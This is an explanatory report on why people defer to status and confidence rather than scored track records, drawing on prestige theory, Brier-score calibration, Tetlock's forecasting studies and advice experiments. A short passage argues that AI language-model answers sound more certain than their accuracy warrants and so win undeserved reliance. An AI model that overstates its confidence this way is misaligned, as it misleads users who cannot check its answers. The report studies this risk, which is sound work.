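# Deference without calculation: why people trust high-status experts and confident AI systems, and when they should

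## The question, the argument and its terms

Deference means adopting someone else's judgment, or giving it extra weight, because it is theirs. Everyone does it. Patients accept a diagnosis they could not have made, voters take a columnist's word on a foreign war, and people now do much the same with large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text that write answers in ordinary language. Psychologists and forecasting researchers have mostly asked what leads people to defer to a source, such as a title or a confident tone, while philosophers have mostly asked what would make a source deserve deference. The answers can differ because a source can be famous and fluent even if nobody has measured how often it is right.

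Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, in *Superforecasting* (2015), illustrate the difference with two men. Thomas Friedman is a *New York Times* columnist whose readers include presidents and chief executives. Bill Flack is a retired Department of Agriculture worker in Kearney, Nebraska. In a forecasting tournament funded by US intelligence agencies, Flack gave probabilities for roughly three hundred questions such as "In the next year, will any country withdraw from the eurozone?" Independent observers dated, recorded and scored every forecast, and only about 2% of the volunteers did as well as he did. Nobody has ever scored Friedman's predictions, and doing so would be hard. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, a transcribed seminar, notes that Friedman tends to write that things "could" or "may" happen, and that people take "could" or "might" to mean anything from about a 10% chance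 to about 85%.

Suppose Friedman writes that a country might well leave the eurozone this year, while Flack puts the chance at 4%. Most people would probably follow Friedman. Tetlock's explanation is that "Who is the better forecaster?" is a hard question, so people answer an easier one, "Who has the higher standing?", and treat the answer as if it settled the hard one. Friedman may still be an excellent forecaster, and Tetlock does not say that Flack is better. He grants that someone could knowingly back Friedman, betting that status and good writing go along with foresight. Much of what follows depends on how good that bet is.

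### Deference, status and trust

Deference here means changing what one believes, or how strongly one believes it, in response to another's judgment. An employee who carries out a plan because the boss said so, while privately thinking it a bad plan, has obeyed without deferring. The two can be hard to separate in practice, since bosses often do know more, and people who act on a view for long enough may forget that they never held it. Deference also comes in degrees. A friend's advice may tip a close choice between two jobs but not overturn a clear preference.

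Status is a person's rank in the eyes of others, however they got it. In *The evolution of prestige*, Henrich and Gil-White (2001) distinguished two ways of getting it. Dominance rests on force or the threat of it, and prestige is what they call "freely conferred deference". In *Prestige-biased social learning*, a review of research on that theory, Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019) explain why people might defer freely. Copying the most skilled person is a good way to learn, but skill can be hard to see. A skilled hunter of large, scattered game may catch nothing through bad luck, so a few days' catch is weak evidence of skill. Learners therefore use things that are easier to see, such as a person's age, possessions, or the attention they already get from others.

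Such a sign is a surface cue, a feature of a source or message that anyone can notice without knowing whether the message is true. Titles, fluent prose and length are surface cues, and so is other people's attention. These cues can be useful, but if each newcomer looks where the crowd is looking, the crowd's size becomes weaker evidence of what anyone in it has checked.

Status is also distinct from expertise. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Yet More Elites Vs Experts*, defines experts as the people who know and do the most on a particular topic, and elites as the people of highest status, which draws on wealth, beauty and celebrity as well as achievement. One person can be both. In an earlier essay, *Experts Versus Elites*, Hanson gives the example of a Nobel laureate who starts writing opinion pieces on everything. Readers who defer to a chemistry laureate on foreign policy as well are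 responding to the name, because the laureate's expertise covers only chemistry.

In this report, quantitative reasoning means reasoning in which someone states probabilities or estimates openly enough for others to check and score them. It need not involve much mathematics. Flack's imagined 4% would qualify even if he had reached it by reading newspapers and adjusting a hunch. A page of equations would not qualify if it concluded only that "a collapse is possible", because that gives no probability or estimate to score.

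Trust also differs from reliance. Trust is an attitude a person feels or expresses toward a source, while reliance is what the person does with its advice. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people who ask LLMs about health, traces the distinction to Lee and See and adds that trust tends to be a broad impression of a system, while reliance involves a judgment case by case. Someone short of time may use an answer they half doubt, and someone who thinks highly of a chatbot may still look up the dose of a medicine. Researchers cannot always observe both trust and reliance. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that a log of conversations with an LLM records what users typed next but mostly does not show their beliefs or later decisions.

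Overreliance means following advice more often than its accuracy warrants. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers commonly use a slightly different definition, under which people overrely when they adopt a wrong output or hand over a task they should have kept. Its example is a programmer who accepts suggested code with a security hole in it. That definition is easy to apply in an experiment, but it can mislead. Someone who always follows an adviser who is right 95% of the time will adopt a wrong answer one time in twenty, yet may have no better policy. So a count of wrong answers accepted shows a problem only when compared with the number of right answers accepted and with how well the person would have done alone.

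### How to score a confident judgment

Suppose two forecasters predict the same ten events, and six of them happen. One forecaster gave every event a 90% chance, and the other gave every event 60%. Both thought each event more likely than not, so they tie at six out of ten on a simple count of right and wrong, and differ only in how sure they were.

The Brier score measures that difference. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1 and an event that does not counts as 0:

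Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here N is the number of events, f the forecast and o the outcome. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. For the forecaster who said 90%, each event that happened adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each event that did not adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The sum is 6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81 = 3.30, and dividing by ten gives 0.33. For the forecaster who said 60%, the sum is 6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36 = 2.40, which gives 0.24. As the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* points out, a person who says 50% every time always scores 0.25. The very confident forecaster did worse than someone who shrugged at every question. (Glenn Brier's original formula of 1950 also counts the "no" side of each question, so it would give exactly double: 0.66 and 0.48.)

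Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of claims that prove true. The forecaster who said 60% was perfectly calibrated, since 60% of the events happened. The other was overconfident by thirty points. In *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, Dorst (2023) describes a milder case, in which people are 80% confident in a set of opinions but only 60% of those opinions are true. He also asks when we can fairly infer from such a mismatch that people are irrational. That question is separate from whether their confidence is a good guide for anyone else.

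Perfect calibration can still be useless. The forecaster who said 60% ten times gave no hint as to which six events would happen. Anyone who knew the overall rate could have produced the same list without looking at a single question. What is missing is discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones, or in forecasting, higher probabilities to the events that happen. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, set out a standard way of splitting the score that shows both qualities at once:

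Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination

Uncertainty is the score of a judge who knows only the overall rate and repeats it for every event. If six of ten events happen, it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often events given that probability happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the overall rate. To see the difference between miscalibration and discrimination, suppose two more forecasters both sort the same ten events into a likely group of five, of which four happen, and a less likely group of five, of which two happen. One gives the groups probabilities of 80% and 40%, and the other gives them 95% and 55%.

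| Forecasts for the ten events | Uncertainty | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 60% for all ten | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 80% for five, 40% for five | 0.24 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 95% for five, 55% for five | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.22 |

The forecaster in the last row is overconfident by fifteen points every time and still beats the perfectly calibrated one who said 60% throughout. A listener who knew the record could correct the overconfidence by subtracting fifteen points, but no similar correction would help with a forecaster who gives the same probability for everything. Listeners can take stated confidence at face value if the forecaster is well calibrated, but they need discrimination to tell which outcomes are more likely than others.

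All of this depends on a track record, a scored history of past judgments on questions whose answers became known. Ten events are far too few to judge anyone by. Tetlock suggests that about fifty questions over a year would give a forecaster reasonable feedback. Scoring also requires forecasts stated as numbers. If an event happens, a "might" that meant 10% adds 0.81 to the sum, while one that meant 85% adds about 0.02. Unless the writer says which was meant, nobody can work out the score, and the writer can claim to have predicted the event.

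### The argument in five premises

Critics of pundits have long complained that people defer to them without asking for any such record. Hanson makes a broader claim in *We Trust The Statusful*, that people trust doctors, lawyers, chief executives and fund managers mainly because of their status, instead of relying on track records or contracts that pay for results. More recent writers have similar worries about AI systems. The argument has the following steps.

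1. People grant deference for status and for confidence.
2. Status and confidence are weak guides to accuracy.
3. Hardly anyone scores the judgments of people with status, and some of those people resist scoring, so the gap between standing and accuracy stays hidden.

Hence status can win deference without calibrated reasoning.

4. AI answers sound more certain than their accuracy warrants.
5. Users respond to how an answer sounds, and they seldom get feedback that would correct them.

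Hence AI systems can win deference in the same way.

The first conclusion is only that status *can* do this. It leaves open how often this happens and does not imply that famous people reason badly. The argument depends most on the second premise, and in particular on the word "weak". Tetlock and Gardner, in *How to See the Future and Know It When You See It*, describe a "confidence heuristic", the habit of judging whether people know what they are talking about by how sure they seem, and they concede that confidence is somewhat correlated with accuracy. If the correlation were strong, people who followed status or confidence would be relying indirectly on a good track record, and there would be little to object to. Experiments on confident advisers bear on the first premise as well as the second, because listeners may drop an adviser who turns out to be wrong. The third premise matters here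 because listeners can only punish errors that they see.

The AI half of the argument differs from the human half. An LLM has no rank among its peers in the way that a columnist does, so users rely on surface cues where Friedman's readers rely on his reputation. Ibrahim and colleagues worry that users end up "conflating stylistic polish with epistemic reliability". The third premise also has no exact counterpart, because AI models do have a record. Companies and outside researchers score them on public tests all the time. But a user can't tell from an average over thousands of test questions whether the answer on the screen is right. Ground-truth feedback, which means learning the right answer soon after a decision, would help. A programmer whose code fails to run gets some at once, but someone who asks about the causes of a war may never get any. The fifth premise is therefore likely to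 hold for some uses of AI and fail for others.

### What wins deference and what deserves it

All five premises describe what happens. They do not imply that people would do better to stop deferring and work things out for themselves. A patient who chooses a surgeon because of the brass plate on the door has chosen for a poor reason, but the surgeon may still be excellent.

Philosophers call a source that merits deference an epistemic authority. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, adopts the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition, which has two conditions: a person must believe that someone is able and willing to help them on a given subject, and the belief must be true because that someone really is in a much better position to know. On questions like those in the tournament, Flack is in a much better position to know than nearly everyone, but almost no one recognises this. Friedman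 is plainly recognised as an authority, but whether he is in a better position to know is unknown. Lange stresses that people can err either by blindly following a flawed system or by rejecting a better judgment in favour of their own worse one. Philosophers disagree about whether an authority's verdict should replace a person's own reasons or be weighed along with them.

The normative question is whether deferring can do as well as calculating for oneself. In one sense it can, because anyone who copied the forecaster who said 80% and 40% would also score 0.20 without estimating anything, and would beat most people who made their own estimates. But the copier has to pick that forecaster out of the four beforehand, and the one who sounded most sure on average was a different forecaster, who said 90% every time.

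## Why people defer to status and confidence

Someone choosing a forecaster before the results are in has much the same problem as a young hunter choosing a teacher. The hunter can't easily tell who is skilled but can see whom everyone else in camp listens to. Henrich and Gil-White based their theory of prestige on this difference between what is hard and easy to see, and researchers have since tested the theory on hunter-gatherers, small children and people playing computer games.

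### Copying the people others already follow

*The evolution of prestige* proposes that deference began as a way to get access to people worth learning from. On this account, people who copied the most successful members of their group learned more than people who copied at random, so natural selection favoured those who could tell good teachers from poor ones. But copying a skill well takes time spent close to the person who has it. A hunter's success may depend on how he makes his bows, aims and tracks, and even on how well he sleeps, and nobody could learn all of that from a distance. So learners flatter the hunter, help him without being asked, and excuse him from some of the duties that bind everyone else, in exchange for being allowed near him.

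A newcomer who knows nothing about hunting can see which hunter others respect most and start by learning from him. Over time this produces a general preference for people who are already popular. Learners also can't tell which of the hunter's habits make him successful, so they copy many of them, perhaps including wearing a lucky charm. The theory therefore predicts that prestigious people will have influence outside the field in which they earned their prestige.

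Jiménez and Mesoudi point out a difficulty with the idea that people defer to experts in exchange for lessons. A teacher with many admirers has little time for each, so deferring to the most admired person may lead to very few lessons. They also treat a confident manner as some evidence of competence, because people who know nothing about a subject usually struggle to talk about it well. But anyone can fake confidence more easily than a following, and people who stand to gain from looking competent have a reason to do so.

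The theory also implies that people should go by results rather than prestige when results are easy to see, because prestige is a substitute for seeing them.

### What the tests found

Jiménez and Mesoudi reviewed nearly twenty years of research and found mixed support for the theory that people defer to prestigious individuals in order to learn from them. Deference helps people learn only if prestige goes with skill at least roughly. Some of the best evidence that it does comes from the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. Researchers had people rank photographs of hunters, then ran an archery contest and several other tests. Men with better reputations had better aim, could pull a stronger bow and knew more animal calls, but their eyesight was no better.

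Results from the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon are harder to interpret. One team asked villagers to list the important men in the village and say why they were important. Formal positions accounted for 72% of the nominations and knowledge for only 2.5%, and the men named for their personal qualities knew no more than others about medicinal plants. This was a poor test because asking for "important" men mixes prestige with power, and because the researchers counted the most common answer about each plant as correct. A second team found that good Tsimane hunters won respect but had no extra say when the village settled a dispute. The men with influence in disputes were those with schooling and fluent Spanish. Respect for hunting seems to have persisted as hunting became less useful, which is one way status can stop reflecting current skill.

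Premise 1 also requires that people follow those with prestige. Atkisson and colleagues tested this with a computer game in which participants designed virtual arrowheads over three hunting seasons and could copy designs from four other people. Participants could see how long others had spent looking at each design throughout the game, but they saw how well each design scored only in the third season. In the first two seasons, they tended to copy the designs that had drawn the most attention, as the theory predicts. In the third, they gave attention and scores about equal weight, although they should have switched to the scores because attention had no relation to success in this game.

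This was the only experiment in the review that compared prestige with a record of success, and the result counts against the expectation that people stop relying on status once they have better information. Jiménez and Mesoudi suggest that participants may have brought a habit from everyday life, that two seasons of relying on attention may have trained them to go on doing so, or that people may need to watch scores for longer before they trust them. In a later online experiment, however, Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020) found support for the theory's key predictions, including that people turn to prestige when they can't see who is scoring well. *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige in an online social learning task* describes the experiment, in which people could copy one another's answers in a quiz.

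Other experiments found no effect of prestige. Children aged two to seven watched two women trying to get stickers out of a puzzle box while bystanders paid close attention to one of them and ignored the other. The children copied pointless actions from both equally often. Adults liked quotations no better when researchers credited them to Vincent van Gogh than when they credited them to an invented "Winston Perkins". This may be because people can tell for themselves whether they like a quotation and lose nothing by liking the wrong one. In a study of portraits, telling people that the pictures belonged to the Museum of Modern Art in New York had little influence on lay people but raised art experts' appreciation, so knowing a subject well may not protect people from the influence of prestige. Jiménez and Mesoudi suggest that prestige matters most when a judgment is difficult and the person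 making it cares about the result.

### Experts, elites and a famous name

The one experiment to test the prediction that prestige spills over into other subjects found evidence against it. Three- and four-year-olds followed the preferences of an adult whom bystanders had watched closely, but those who had seen bystanders watch her choose foods followed her only on food, not on toys or tools. Hanson thinks adults let prestige spill over all the time, and that this explains why people so often listen to elites more than to experts.

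One of Hanson's examples is the academic conference. Speakers keep to what they have studied when they give a talk, but on a panel they comment on whatever comes up, and audiences seem to enjoy the panel at least as much. He also compares news reports with opinion columns. He considers it clear that the reports are more accurate on average, yet columnists write about every issue of the day and readers love them. These are informal observations, and it is easy to think of other explanations. Panels are livelier than lectures, and columnists may win readers by writing well. People can also enjoy listening to someone without believing what they say.

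The philosopher Agnes Callard raises a more basic objection in Minds Almost Meeting's *Experts vs. elites [Revisited]*, a podcast conversation with Hanson. She doubts that anyone is elite in general. In her view, either elites are good at something specific, such as managing people, and we should name that skill, or they are only good at convincing others that they are elite, which makes the definition circular. If Callard is right, much of what looks like deference to status is really an estimate of some particular skill. Hanson replies that groups often need a shared ranking, accurate or not, to choose a leader or fill a committee without a fight, much as they need to agree on a speed limit. But this explains why people go along with those of high status better than why they believe them, since someone can accept the chair's ruling to keep the peace and still think the chair is wrong.

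Huber and colleagues (2022) ran a tighter test in *Nobel and novice*. They invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance manuscript written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known early-career researcher. Each reviewer saw only the laureate's name, only the junior author's name, or no name. Among those who sent in a review, 23% recommended rejection when they saw the laureate's name, 48% when they saw no name, and 65% when they saw the junior author's.

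These reviewers were specialists with the whole paper in front of them, so they could judge it directly, but the author's name still influenced them. It's harder to say that they were wrong, because a reviewer can't check every step of a paper, and a laureate's past work may be fair evidence about the unchecked steps. The experiment used one manuscript in one field, and it can't show which group of reviewers judged the paper correctly. But it does show deference in the sense that matters for premise 1, because the reviewers gave the same paper more credit when they thought someone eminent had written it.

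### The preference for confident advisers

Most of the experiments on confidence use advisers with no reputation. *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who gave the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated. The other always leaned the same way but more strongly, saying 80%, for example, when the first said 65%. Both advisers were right on 18 of the 24 stocks, according to *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013). A Wake Forest University press release about the research, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), reports that two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident adviser.

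Price and Stone explain this with the confidence heuristic, which Tetlock and Gardner also describe. In the third experiment, the students' estimates of how often each adviser had been right favoured the extreme adviser, although both had been right equally often.

A more charitable explanation, which Sah and colleagues discuss, is that students paid attention to accuracy but scored it badly, by counting how often each adviser was closer and ignoring how much worse the extreme adviser's misses were. Suppose, to simplify the numbers, that the moderate adviser had said 75% for every stock and the extreme adviser 90%. Both were right on 18 of 24 stocks, which is exactly 75%, so the moderate adviser would be perfectly calibrated and have the better Brier score, 0.19 against 0.21. But the extreme adviser would have been closer on all 18 stocks that both got right, so a student who counted who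 was closer each time would have put the extreme adviser ahead by 18 to 6. This doesn't obviously explain why students misremembered the number of correct calls, so both explanations may be partly true.

Confidence can also produce status. *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence* (Anderson, Brion, Moore and Kennedy, 2012) reports studies of this in several settings, including project teams of MBA students. The students were asked which historical names, events and books they recognised from a list, without being told that some entries were invented. Those who claimed to recognise the invented entries were overrating their own knowledge, and by the end of the semester they tended to have higher status in their teams. Their teammates had weeks to notice the overconfidence, but teamwork rarely measures a person's knowledge as clearly as a test score does. If confidence wins people status,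 and status then wins them deference, the two halves of premise 1 reinforce each other.

Gaertig and Simmons (2023) attribute overconfident advice partly to advisers honestly overestimating how much they know. They also cite research suggesting that some advisers knowingly exaggerate because they expect to be penalized for expressing uncertainty.

### What happens when errors come to light

Overstating one's confidence can backfire. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney and colleagues (2007) asked people to judge hypothetical witnesses in a trial. Before any error came out, people found the confident witness more believable. But when a witness turned out to be wrong about something, they lost much more credibility if they had been sure of it, and a witness who had admitted doubts could end up more credible than one who had not. People apparently assume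 at first that confidence is a fair guide to accuracy, then revise that assumption when they discover an error.

Sah and colleagues wanted to know why confident advisers had kept their advantage after feedback in the stock experiments but not in the courtroom ones. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to guess the weights of ten strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs. After each guess, participants got advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body, and could then revise their guess. More accurate guesses raised their chance of winning $100. Some advisers averaged 95% confidence and others 30%. For the first five photographs, accurate advisers always named the correct ten-pound band, inaccurate ones always missed by 20 to 40 pounds, and participants learned the true weight after each photograph.

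The participants then rated their adviser's credibility on a five-point scale, and the ratings fit the courtroom result. They rated accurate advisers slightly higher if the advisers had been confident (4.00) than if they had been unsure (3.67), but they rated inaccurate advisers lower if they had been confident (2.23) than if they had been unsure (2.84).

The researchers also measured how far people moved towards the advice. Someone who first guessed 150 pounds, heard 170 and settled on 164 had moved 14 of the 20 pounds, or 70% of the way. On this measure, accuracy mattered and confidence made no clear difference. People moved 84% of the way towards accurate advisers and 54% of the way towards advisers who had been wrong five times running. That is a lot of influence for an adviser with that record, but these participants knew that their adviser had seen a better picture than they had.

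A second study, with 377 people and five photographs, varied the feedback. One group learned for free after each photograph whether the adviser had been right, another never found out, and a third could find out by giving up one of their lottery tickets for the prize. The table shows how far people moved towards the advice.

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
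|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Available for one ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |

The gap in the first row is small enough to be chance, but the gaps in the other two rows are not. Without feedback, people moved nearly all the way towards the confident adviser, whether or not the adviser was right, because they had no way to check. Moving further towards the confident adviser may have been sensible. If all you know is that one adviser is 95% sure and another is 30% sure, the first seems more likely to be right unless you have reason to think that advisers exaggerate.

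Deference is harder to defend among the participants who could buy feedback. Only 35% of those with a confident adviser bought any, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one. So people were less likely to check the advisers whose mistakes would have misled them most. Those who never bought feedback moved 0.83 of the way towards confident advisers and 0.42 towards unsure ones, while among buyers the difference disappeared. But buyers chose to buy feedback, so they may have been more careful people to begin with.

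Participants without feedback also relied on confident advisers more than their reported trust would suggest. They gave these advisers a middling credibility rating of 3.54, well below the 4.41 that confident advisers earned when people could see that they were accurate. Yet participants followed accurate, confident advisers about as closely with or without feedback, so a survey that measured only trust would have missed most of the effect.

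None of this fully explains the stock experiments, where students got feedback and still preferred the overconfident adviser. Sah and colleagues suggest that those students had less reason to pay attention, because they made no forecasts of their own and don't seem to have had money at stake. The exaggeration was also much smaller. It's easy to see that an adviser who is 95% sure and misses five times out of five is overconfident, but 24 stocks are too few to show that an adviser is fifteen percentage points too confident. This suggests that feedback protects people against gross overconfidence but may do little against mild overconfidence.

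### Sounding unsure and giving a probability

Listeners don't punish every admission of uncertainty, so an honest forecaster like Flack may be able to compete with a bluffer. Gaertig and Simmons's earlier paper, *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice about uncertain events and then rated it or chose between advisers. As in earlier research, they thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure". But they did not mark advisers down for giving a probability or a range, or for saying that one outcome was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, they more often picked the one whose advice acknowledged the uncertainty.

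An adviser can therefore say "There's a 70% chance of rain" in a confident voice. Listeners seem to mind when advisers doubt their own knowledge, as in "I'm not sure", but not when they say the event itself is uncertain. This seems slightly at odds with the stock experiments, where people preferred the more extreme probabilities. Perhaps a listener who hears 65% and 80% for the same stock takes the higher number as a sign of better information, but has no such reason to prefer certainty about something that everyone knows is uncertain.

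Some listeners go further and distrust extreme confidence. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people who tend to think reflectively rate moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, in areas including financial advice and sport. But in the stock experiments, students who enjoyed effortful thinking were if anything more drawn to the extreme adviser, so it's unclear how far thoughtfulness protects anyone. The same research found that advisers who make several predictions look more expert when their confidence varies from one to the next, even if it is lower on average. Varied confidence is a reasonable sign to look for, because a forecaster with good discrimination has to give different probabilities to different events. But it can mislead, since anyone can vary their numbers without knowing which should be high and which low.

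### When high status costs trust

High status can also make some listeners trust a speaker less. In *Status Distrust of Scientific Experts*, Desmond describes a mother of three in a rural area who refuses government physicians' offer to vaccinate her daughter against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer. She worries that the programme is a large experiment or an attempt at population control, and nothing the doctors say about testing or safety changes her mind.

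Desmond argues that her suspicion may be reasonable, though many people would call it irrational. People of low status have little say in collective decisions, so they are exposed to the preferences of people who have more. If they aren't confident that those people share their values, they can't be confident that anyone will give their interests proper weight. High status is then a reason for suspicion in itself. More evidence of the doctors' competence won't remove her suspicion, because it never depended on doubting their competence. If they don't care about her, being clever may make them more dangerous.

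The argument depends on whether she has good grounds to think that the physicians don't care about her interests. Desmond offers some historical support. In the nineteenth century, trained town doctors were about as bad at curing disease as quacks were, yet only the doctors were respected, and some sociologists have concluded that professions pursue status at least as keenly as they serve their clients. Prestige can also bring power, as when an admired specialist gains a say over other people's jobs. But Desmond claims only that stubborn distrust *could* be rational in this way. The argument doesn't show that it usually is, or that the conspiracy theories are true.

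This kind of distrust also seems uncommon. In a 2019 Ipsos poll across 23 countries, which Desmond cites, scientists were the most trusted of 17 occupations and politicians the least, with 60% of respondents trusting scientists and 9% trusting politicians. The low figure for politicians shows that rank alone doesn't win trust. The mother in the example still pays attention to status, but she takes it as a reason to distrust someone rather than trust them.

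Premise 1 therefore holds best when a question is hard, people care about the answer, they have no particular reason to suspect the source's motives, and errors stay hidden or take effort to look up. The evidence for the last condition is stronger for confidence than for status. Sah and colleagues found that confidence gained influence when they removed feedback, but none of these studies tested whether a famous name does too. The closest evidence comes from the arrowhead game, where people kept following the crowd's attention even though they could see the scores. Visible failures may therefore hurt an eminent source less than they hurt a confident stranger. Friedman's readers have no scores to go on, so they, like many people reading a confident answer from an LLM, are in the same position as the participants who never learned whether their adviser was right.

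## Whether status and confidence go with accurate judgment

Nobody has scored Friedman's predictions, but from the mid-1980s Tetlock scored those of nearly three hundred people in similar lines of work. His results, published in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), count against both fame and confidence as signs of accurate judgment, though in different ways. They don't show that experts know nothing about the future, although critics have quoted them ever since, sometimes as proof of that.

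### Political experts and the dart-throwing chimpanzee

Tetlock's anonymous volunteers were economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists whose work involved some forecasting. As Jason Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*, a summary of Tetlock's book, Tetlock described three possible outcomes and asked the experts to divide ten points across these by likelihood. For example, they might judge whether an economy would grow by less than 1.75%, by 1.75% to 3.25%, or by more. Over almost twenty years, he compared their answers with what happened and scored the experts on calibration and discrimination.

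Gardner and Tetlock summarise the results in Cato Unbound's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011). The experts made about 28,000 predictions. On average they did only slightly better than random guessing among three outcomes and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Statistical models beat everyone. But Collins notes that the experts did better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates, so they evidently knew something. Gardner and Tetlock think extra knowledge stops improving predictions at about the level of an attentive reader of a good news magazine. Beyond that, they put the predictive value of doctorates, professorships and Nobel Prizes close to zero. A well-read amateur like Flack may therefore have nearly all the subject knowledge that helps.

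The experts were also too sure of themselves. Tetlock says in the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that events they gave a 90% chance happened about 70% of the time. Someone with that record gets a Brier score of 0.25, the same as someone who says 50% every time. Saying 70% would have improved the score to 0.21. According to David Epstein's *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), 15% of the events that experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of the events they called a sure thing did not.

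Those last figures are embarrassing for the experts, but they also show that the experts' confidence was somewhat informative. Events that they called sure happened several times as often as events that they called impossible. It can therefore be useful to compare how sure an expert is of different predictions, but it's much riskier to compare how sure two experts are and side with the surer one.

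The experts in Tetlock's study differed mainly in how they thought, and the more confident style was less accurate. Borrowing from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock called the experts who applied one big idea everywhere hedgehogs, and those who drew on many ideas foxes. Hedgehogs were far more likely to call things certain or impossible, and they did much worse than random guessing. Foxes said "maybe" and "however" more often. They did slightly better than random guessing, and sometimes slightly better than a rule that predicted more of the same. When a result surprised them, foxes also changed their minds more, by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, compared with about 19% for hedgehogs.

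Sharon Begley reports in *Why Pundits Get Things Wrong* that Tetlock found that degrees, policy experience and access to classified information did not predict accuracy, and that the pundits who got the most media attention made the worst forecasts. In the Wharton interview, Tetlock explains this by imagining a producer who has to choose between two guests. One is certain that fundamentalists will soon seize power in Saudi Arabia. The other thinks things will probably stay as they are, for reasons that take a while to explain. The producer picks the first, because hedgehogs (experts who rely on one big idea) make better television. Tetlock says in WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* that hedgehogs also make more than their share of the spectacular correct predictions that people remember, although foxes (experts who draw on many ideas) are more accurate on average. One such prediction can sustain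 a pundit's reputation for years if nobody keeps track of the wrong ones.

On this account, fame and inaccuracy go together because both come from boldness. The study can't rule out that fame itself makes people careless. It also compares experts only with one another, so it gives no reason to prefer a layperson's view of a foreign war to a famous columnist's. Friedman could be an exception, but the results make his fame a poor reason to trust him over a less famous expert.

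### Reputation among colleagues

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether experts can predict how well their colleagues will answer factual questions. They ran six workshops with 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, biosecurity and ecology. The participants introduced themselves, then privately rated from 0 to 10 how well they expected each person present, including themselves, to do on test questions. A person's status was the average rating they received from the others. Everyone then answered five to ten factual questions from their field, saw how the group's estimates compared, and answered again, in most cases after a discussion.

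People largely agreed about who would do well. Self-ratings correlated with peer ratings at 0.68 to 0.94, even in workshops where most participants were strangers who had heard only a one-minute introduction. In every workshop, people with more years of experience tended to be rated higher, but the ratings were much less closely related to the accuracy of people's answers. The correlation between status and accuracy ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 in the first round and from −0.12 to 0.47 in the second. None of these correlations was statistically significant, and Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to identify the accurate people is to test them.

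That conclusion is a little stronger than the data support. Higher status went with greater accuracy in four of the six workshops in the first round and five in the second, and the average correlation was about 0.2 in both rounds. Each workshop had only 13 to 25 people, so a correlation had to be large to reach significance. Participants also answered so few questions that luck will have blurred the difference between good and poor judges. Status was probably a slightly useful guide to accuracy. With a correlation of 0.2, someone who always backed the higher-rated of two participants would pick the more accurate one about 56% of the time.

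The group's average answer on the second round was about as accurate as its most highly rated member's answer, or more accurate. This comparison somewhat favors the group, because it uses the group's answers from after discussion but the top-rated member's from before it.

### Experienced judgment against a formula

Burgman's specialists estimated facts, whereas psychologists and parole boards more often have to combine facts, such as test scores and a case history, into a prediction about one person. They can do this in their heads (clinical prediction) or with a formula (mechanical prediction). Grove and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, combined 136 studies comparing the two methods in health and human behaviour.

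The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the human judges were clearly more accurate in 6% to 16%. So the judges did about as well as the formulas or better in half to two thirds of the studies. Relying on human judgment may be good enough when no formula is available, but it's harder to justify when one is free to use.

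The formulas kept their advantage however experienced the judges were, which matters more for premise 2. The judges did worse relative to the formulas when their information included an interview, perhaps because meeting someone makes judges feel better informed than they are. Experts still have to decide what should go into a formula, and building one requires a set of past cases with known outcomes.

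### Where expertise does track accuracy

Daniel Kahneman documented errors of judgment, while Gary Klein studied people such as fire commanders, whose snap decisions are often excellent. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they tried to work out when each of them was right. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that cues the expert can notice reliably predict what happens later, and the expert must have had long practice with rapid, clear feedback to learn those cues. They added that experts can feel just as sure of an intuition when these conditions are not met.

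Weather forecasters meet both conditions. The atmosphere follows physical regularities, and a forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow finds out the next day whether it rained. Gardner and Tetlock report that weather forecasters are among the best-calibrated professionals studied, along with bridge players. Forecasters become less skillful as they look further ahead, but they can stay well calibrated, because a forecaster who knows nothing about a day three weeks away can give the usual frequency of rain at that time of year.

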